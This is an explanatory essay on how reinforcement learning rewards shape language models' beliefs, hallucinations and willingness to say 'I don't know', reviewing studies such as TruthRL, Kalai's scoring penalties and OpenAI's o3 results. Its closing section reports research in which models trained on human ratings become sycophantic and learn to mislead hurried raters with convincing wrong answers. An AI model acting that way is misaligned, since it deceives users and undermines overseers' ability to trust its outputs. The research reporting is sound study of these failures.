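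The difference between the two rewards matters when evidence is misleading. An agent that has seen only calm, flat water for a hundred miles can reasonably believe the sea is level, but a reward based on truth would penalise it for something it couldn't have known. That reward also requires a simulator to supply the true state. Both rewards act on beliefs the agent writes down during the task, so a model could learn to write what scores well there, and its beliefs would still need to be tested outside the task.

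### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

Even a large improvement in a model's answers may come from what it had already read. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

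pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

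Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had a single attempt, but worse when each had many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger model, did add new patterns of reasoning. On this account, reinforcement learning selects from what the model learned in pretraining, and new knowledge still comes from text.

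Solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts is weak evidence that a base model knew how to solve it, since enough guesses will hit some answers by luck. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that a well-chosen sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base model. The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest how both sides could be right. Training with a small budget made a rare action rarer, but training with a budget four to eight times as large usually made that action the norm. A short study and a long one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

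Silver's claim doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Suppose the flat-earthers' model answers "flat" 98 percent of the time and "round" 2 percent of the time, and training reverses those percentages. Training has added nothing new, because the model could already produce "round". But if the model also uses the new answer in its inferences and decisions, it has given up a false belief. Selecting among answers the model can already produce is therefore enough to correct errors that some of the training text contradicts. It can't supply a truth that the model has no realistic chance of producing, which is where Silver thinks interaction is indispensable.

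### Gains from random rewards

Some improvements under reinforcement learning don't depend on accurate feedback. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

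This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. If the reward R doesn't depend on the answer y, then

E[R · ∇θ log pθ(y | x)] = E[R] · E[∇θ log pθ(y | x)] = 0,

since the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one, and raising some must lower others. One proposed explanation is clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can change a probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit, because that would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore hold back unlikely words more than likely ones, and strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen models often solve mathematical problems by writing code, which may have helped them here. In a related analysis, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that updates under random rewards mainly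 change how varied the model's outputs are.

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains largely vanished on problems from a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. A third group of researchers found gains in other model families and argued that the effect depends on how strong a model already is. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

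The prompt can also affect the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematical problem. The instruction could still bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

These results provide a control that experiments on belief revision should copy. If a model gives up its belief that the Earth is flat after training in the voyage simulator, researchers should train a second copy in the same simulator with random rewards, which contain no information about the Earth's shape. If the second copy changes its answer just as often, the rewards didn't correct the belief, and the training only brought out something the model had read.

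### Rewards from real outcomes

Simulators reflect what their designers believe, so flat-earthers would presumably build one with a flat Earth. Rewards based on real events avoid this problem. Forecasting is the cheapest way to get them. A model gives a probability q that something will happen, and once the outcome is known, it earns

R = −(q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If the true probability is p, the average reward is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. A model that gives 0.9 to events that happen 70 percent of the time loses an average of 0.04 on each forecast, whatever its human raters believe. Developers can collect thousands of such questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provided that the answers aren't already in the model's training text.

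This reward depends on the world, but the model doesn't act on the world to get it. If forecasting practice corrected a false belief, that would show that the model needed feedback, but not that it needed to act on the world. The reward also corrects only beliefs that affect the forecasts. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict eclipses quite well from their tables, so a model trained to forecast eclipses might keep their theory.

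A laboratory would also let a model intervene. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched in 2025, plans to have AI systems propose physics and chemistry experiments, run them in automated laboratories and learn from the results. The measurements would provide the reward, whereas GPT-1900's rewards came from a modern language model that had read the right answers. This plan is the closest to what Silver asks for, but it does not show that a model gives up false beliefs when it learns from experiments.

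Physical experiments are also slow. If a laboratory ran 100 experiments a day, a model that proposed the right one once in a million attempts would take about 27 years, on average, to propose it. In a simulator, a model can fail millions of times and learn only from its successes, but this would take too long in a laboratory. The model would have to learn from what each failed experiment measured, or start with beliefs accurate enough that it tried the right experiment within its first few thousand attempts.

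## How rewards affect factual errors and admissions of ignorance

An assistant usually has no environment in which to test its answers to questions about history or medicine. Its developers can still reward those answers using an answer key or human ratings. Such rewards may change what the model treats as true. They may also only teach it to say "I don't know" where it used to guess, which would reduce its false statements without changing its beliefs.

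### Answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model to copy correct answers can teach it to make things up. The Decoder's report of the talk gives two of his examples. If the training examples include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, the model already has the answer from pretraining and learns to state it. If they also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, but the pretraining text never mentioned *Solo*, the model is trained to give a correct answer that nothing it had learned supports. Copying many such answers teaches the model to name something specific whether or not it learned the answer in pretraining.

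Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the people who write training examples can't see which facts the model has learned, so they can't avoid questions it is unable to answer. The same problem arises when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model copies facts it never learned, and may also copy "I don't know" on questions it could have answered.

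Rewarding the model's own answers avoids this. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time when it recalls a fact and 2 percent of the time when it makes one up. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, recalled answers average 0.80 and invented ones −0.96. If the model's internal state differs between the two cases, training can teach it to answer in the first and decline in the second. Schulman thought that models could already estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question. But a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some examples.

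Goldberg also gives a more general reason to prefer rewards, which is close to Silver's view. A learner who sees only examples depends on what the teacher chooses to show, and may keep a mistake that those examples don't reveal. The learner can discover such a mistake by proposing an answer and being told it is wrong. This is interaction with a teacher instead of the world, and it works only if the teacher tells the truth.

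Two of Goldberg's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the model trained on example answers made things up less often than both the base model and the version trained on human ratings. Another reader replied that the advantage over the version trained on human ratings held only for the largest model. The second objector said that training which adjusts all the weights might teach the model that the film is called *Solo*, as pretraining would have done.

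### An early test of Schulman's argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked it factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is, and sampled 170 answers to each. If none was correct, they counted the fact as unknown to the model. They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets of correct answers with different shares of unknown facts.

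The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. When they continued for 50 passes through the data, accuracy on new questions fell. A simple formula predicted it fairly well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same for unknown facts. If newly learned facts make up half of the training set, they lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

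The effect was largest when the training set consisted entirely of true facts that the model didn't know. Accuracy was 37.5 percent with early stopping and 25.8 percent after 50 passes. On facts that the model had reliably answered correctly before, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

The reason is less clear. The model may have learned a habit of making things up, as Schulman suggested, or the new facts may have interfered with the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which suggests a third explanation. For example, a model that has just learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might start placing other towns there too.

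Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in the training data. After 50 passes through a training set in which half the facts were unknown, the model trained on the original answers got 38.8 percent of test questions right and 61.2 percent wrong. The model trained on the replaced answers declined 44.4 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of the rest right, or 34.4 percent right and 21.2 percent wrong overall. That is about four fewer correct answers and 40 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. The experiment used only one model, and it didn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test whether rewards do better.

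### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Rewards teach a model to admit ignorance only if the scoring makes this worthwhile. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance unless the guess is certain to be wrong. Even a birthday picked at random has an expected score of 1/365.

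Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an honest refusal may still score below a flawed answer. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and the version they release, so the tests influence models even though they don't change the weights directly. A method that makes a model more honest about its ignorance can therefore appear to make it worse.

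Their remedy is an old one from school examinations, to deduct points for wrong answers. If t is the confidence below which a model should decline, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60 percent confident has an expected score of

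0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

if it answers, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. At 80 percent confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it pays under both systems.

Some earlier tests of language models penalized errors, but they usually didn't tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question. One model can then do well whatever the penalty, by guessing when there is no penalty and declining to answer when it is unsure and the penalty is high. They also want to add these penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since developers can easily ignore a separate test of hallucination.

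A confidence threshold changes when a model should answer, but not what it believes. A model that is 95 percent sure the Earth is flat will say so at a threshold of 75 percent, and will stay silent only if the threshold is above 95 percent.

### Reasoning models that answered more

OpenAI (2025) published a well-known example of the difference between accuracy and reliability in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. One of the tests, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. The table shows the results per 100 questions for both models and the earlier o1. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two if both rates are shares of all the questions.

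| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 31 | −1 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 26 | −40 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | −12 | −108 |

Of the three models, o3 answered the most questions correctly. It gave 12 more right answers than o1 but also 17 more wrong ones, so o1 scores higher if a wrong answer loses at least as many points as a right answer gains. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and that smaller models such as o4-mini have less world knowledge. It said it needed more research to understand the cause.

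These results don't show that reinforcement learning made o3 less reliable, because OpenAI had trained o1 in the same general way. The difference was also smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o3 got 49 percent right and 51 percent wrong, while o1 got 47 percent right and 44 percent wrong.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared four small open models before and after training them on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After training, the models almost never did so, even when a problem had no answer. On a test made up of problems with missing or contradictory key information, they declined to answer at most 2 percent of the time.

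In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Shi and colleagues removed the information that the sequence starts at 1, so the problem no longer had a single answer. The model assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 75 percent of the unanswerable math problems, up from none. It also declined 70 percent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, up from 1 percent. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters declined only 1 percent of the unanswerable math problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by a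 few percentage points, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on problems from one competition.

This training doesn't quite teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. If a problem has an answer but the model can't find it, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. The model is rewarded for declining only when the problem is faulty, so it learns to look for missing information. The labels were also imperfect, since about 13 percent of the altered problems in a sample failed the researchers' check. The tests of ordinary accuracy covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that declines 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, as one of the Qwen models did, also declines many answerable ones.

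### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward closer to what Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for "I don't know" when p is above 50 percent.

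The model attempts each question several times, and the training compares the attempts with their average, as in the group-relative methods described earlier. Suppose it gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading all four attempts get the same score, so the weights don't change. With the new reward, the average is −0.75, and "I don't know" is 0.75 above it. More generally, before the method rescales the scores, the update for "I don't know" has a factor of

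0 − (right − wrong)/N = (wrong − right)/N,

where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of each among the N attempts. The training makes the model more likely to decline if most of its answers to the question were wrong, and less likely if most were right. Nobody has to know beforehand which facts the model has learned, because its own attempts provide this information.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions after different kinds of training. The model answered without access to any documents. The last column covers questions it declined to answer or didn't answer clearly.

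| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Copying correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Copying, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

These results support Schulman's claim about copying, since training on correct answers increased the share of wrong ones by 22 percentage points. Rewarding the model's own answers also increased wrong answers when the grading was only right or wrong. The model gave more right answers too, but it stopped declining to answer altogether. Only the reward that scored admitting ignorance differently from answering wrongly cut wrong answers sharply while keeping nearly all the right ones.

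Right-or-wrong grading did less harm when the model could read relevant documents. Right answers rose from 37.7 to 52.2 percent, and wrong ones fell from 54.1 to 47.7 percent. The reward of 1, 0 or −1, also with documents, produced fewer right answers (44.4 percent) but far fewer wrong ones (18.8 percent).

In the test without documents, the model trained with this reward gave slightly fewer right answers than before, so it avoided errors mostly by declining to answer. It isn't clear whether it still held the false beliefs behind those errors. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when someone asks which country lies south of Rwanda might still plan a route as though Uganda lay there. Wei and colleagues didn't test for this.

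The reward is also least effective against the firmest false beliefs, because it changes nothing if the model answers "Uganda" in every attempt. If the model answers "I don't know" once in a hundred attempts, training can make this more common, but it will not produce "Burundi" unless the model sometimes gives that answer too. So the most likely improvement is that the model admits ignorance instead of giving a false answer.

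### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also state how confident it is, so that readers can decide for themselves whether to rely on an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a probability q that it is right. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = Y − (q − Y)².

The second part is the reward for forecasts described earlier. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected reward is

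p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. If it does so, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30 percent chance earns 0.09.

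The logarithmic score, a common alternative reward for accurate confidence, lacks this property. It is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even if the model correctly stated its confidence as 50 percent. A model could do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

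Damani and colleagues found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made models' stated confidence less accurate. The reward they designed made it more accurate without lowering the share of right answers. A model trained with it can report doubt about a belief without giving the belief up. But accuracy here is measured against the answer key, which may contain its writers' mistakes.

Long answers are harder to score than short ones. Schulman noted that they often mix true and false information, and that a program of 100 lines may contain a single error. Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are true favours saying little, because an answer with a single safe claim scores 100 percent, while one with nine true claims and one false claim scores 90. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore also rewarded detail and relevance. On six tests,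 their method reduced the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and made answers 23 percent more detailed.

### Overconfidence in frontier models

Later tests on frontier models suggest that the problem persisted. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models the scoring rules. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for an error was larger. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative total scores, which were worse than they would have got by answering "I don't know" to every question.

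A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that

right − 3 × wrong < 0,

and so less than 75 percent of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it should have answered only when it was more than 75 percent sure. With a penalty of 9, less than 90 percent were right. SimpleQA is a difficult test, so the models' answers to everyday questions are probably more reliable. But a model can decline difficult questions, and these models didn't do so often enough.

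The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so it lowered scores when only accuracy counted. When the researchers stated the scoring rules and deducted points for errors, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. Checking for agreement can catch guesses, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai, but not a stable false belief, which produces the same wrong answer both times.

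In November 2025, the company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Only three of the models it tested at the time scored above zero. These results don't cover models released since. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers, either. Kalai and colleagues note that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its later GPT-5-mini but gave far more wrong answers.

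Better models and search engines may eventually answer most of the questions in such tests. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions, such as those about unpublished birthdays, will remain unanswerable, so accuracy across all possible questions can't reach 100 percent.

### Learning what raters approve of

All of these rewards depend on an answer key, and many questions don't have one. Training on human preferences relies on raters instead, so the model interacts with people's opinions. Schulman acknowledged in his talk that such training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters may lack the information to check a claim. They also usually say only which of two answers is better, so the model can't learn from a single comparison whether the worse answer was slightly vague or completely false.

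Suppose a rater compares a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one. She recognises the truth 30 percent of the time, and otherwise picks the answer that sounds better, which is the wrong one. The wrong answer then wins 70 percent of the comparisons. By the formula for the reward model given earlier, its score will be higher by

ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

More ratings from people like her would only make this estimate more precise. The language model would learn to give the wrong answer, or to sound more confident.

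Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described reinforcement learning from human feedback as a chain of approximations, each of which can move the result further from the goal. Here the goal is a true answer, the rater's judgement stands in for it, and the reward model stands in for the rater. According to Lambert's course on human-preference training, a model optimized too hard for such a substitute usually gets better at first by the standard that developers care about, then gets worse even though its reward keeps rising.

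Training on human preferences can increase or reduce factual errors. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with other methods, including human-preference training. Without documents, preference training lowered Llama's right answers from 32.1 to 20.7 percent and raised its wrong ones from 53.1 to 57.8 percent. With documents, it raised right answers from 37.7 to 42.9 percent and lowered wrong ones from 54.1 to 49.6 percent. On CRAG, one of the four question sets, wrong answers fell by about nine points even without documents. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, and it can reduce the errors that raters are able to recognise.

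Training on human ratings may reinforce errors that raters share. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that all five assistants it tested tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In existing human ratings, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A flat-earther who asks such an assistant about the horizon may therefore get support for a belief that the assistant doesn't hold. Giving way under pressure in a conversation is a different failure, though the same ratings may encourage both.

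Models can also learn to make their mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. After training on human preferences, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems. The researchers had not tried to train a deceptive model. The training rewarded answers that looked right, and with so little time to check, people often couldn't tell whether they were right.

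A convincing false answer doesn't have to come from a false belief. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. For each statement, they compared the probability b that the model gives to its being true with the claim c that the model makes, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their index is

B = 1 − |correlation between b and c|.

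A model that always says what it believes scores close to 0 on the index, as does one that always says the opposite, because the claims of both depend on their beliefs. A model that makes the same claim whatever it believes scores close to 1, which fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as indifference to the truth. The index rose after human-preference training, so at least some of the damage was to what the models said rather than to what they believed, although this result depends on how well b measures belief.

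Developers can try to improve the ratings. Schulman suggested using other AI models to help raters, because they were finding it hard to keep up with the answers they had to judge. A model that can look things up might catch a false claim that a hurried rater would miss, but one trained on the same text as the model being judged may share its error.

Another approach is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues had raters judge a model's advice after seeing a simulated outcome of following it. Models trained on these ratings were more useful to people than models trained on immediate approval. This resembles Silver and Sutton's distinction between approving a cake recipe and tasting the cake, except that a language model simulated the outcome.
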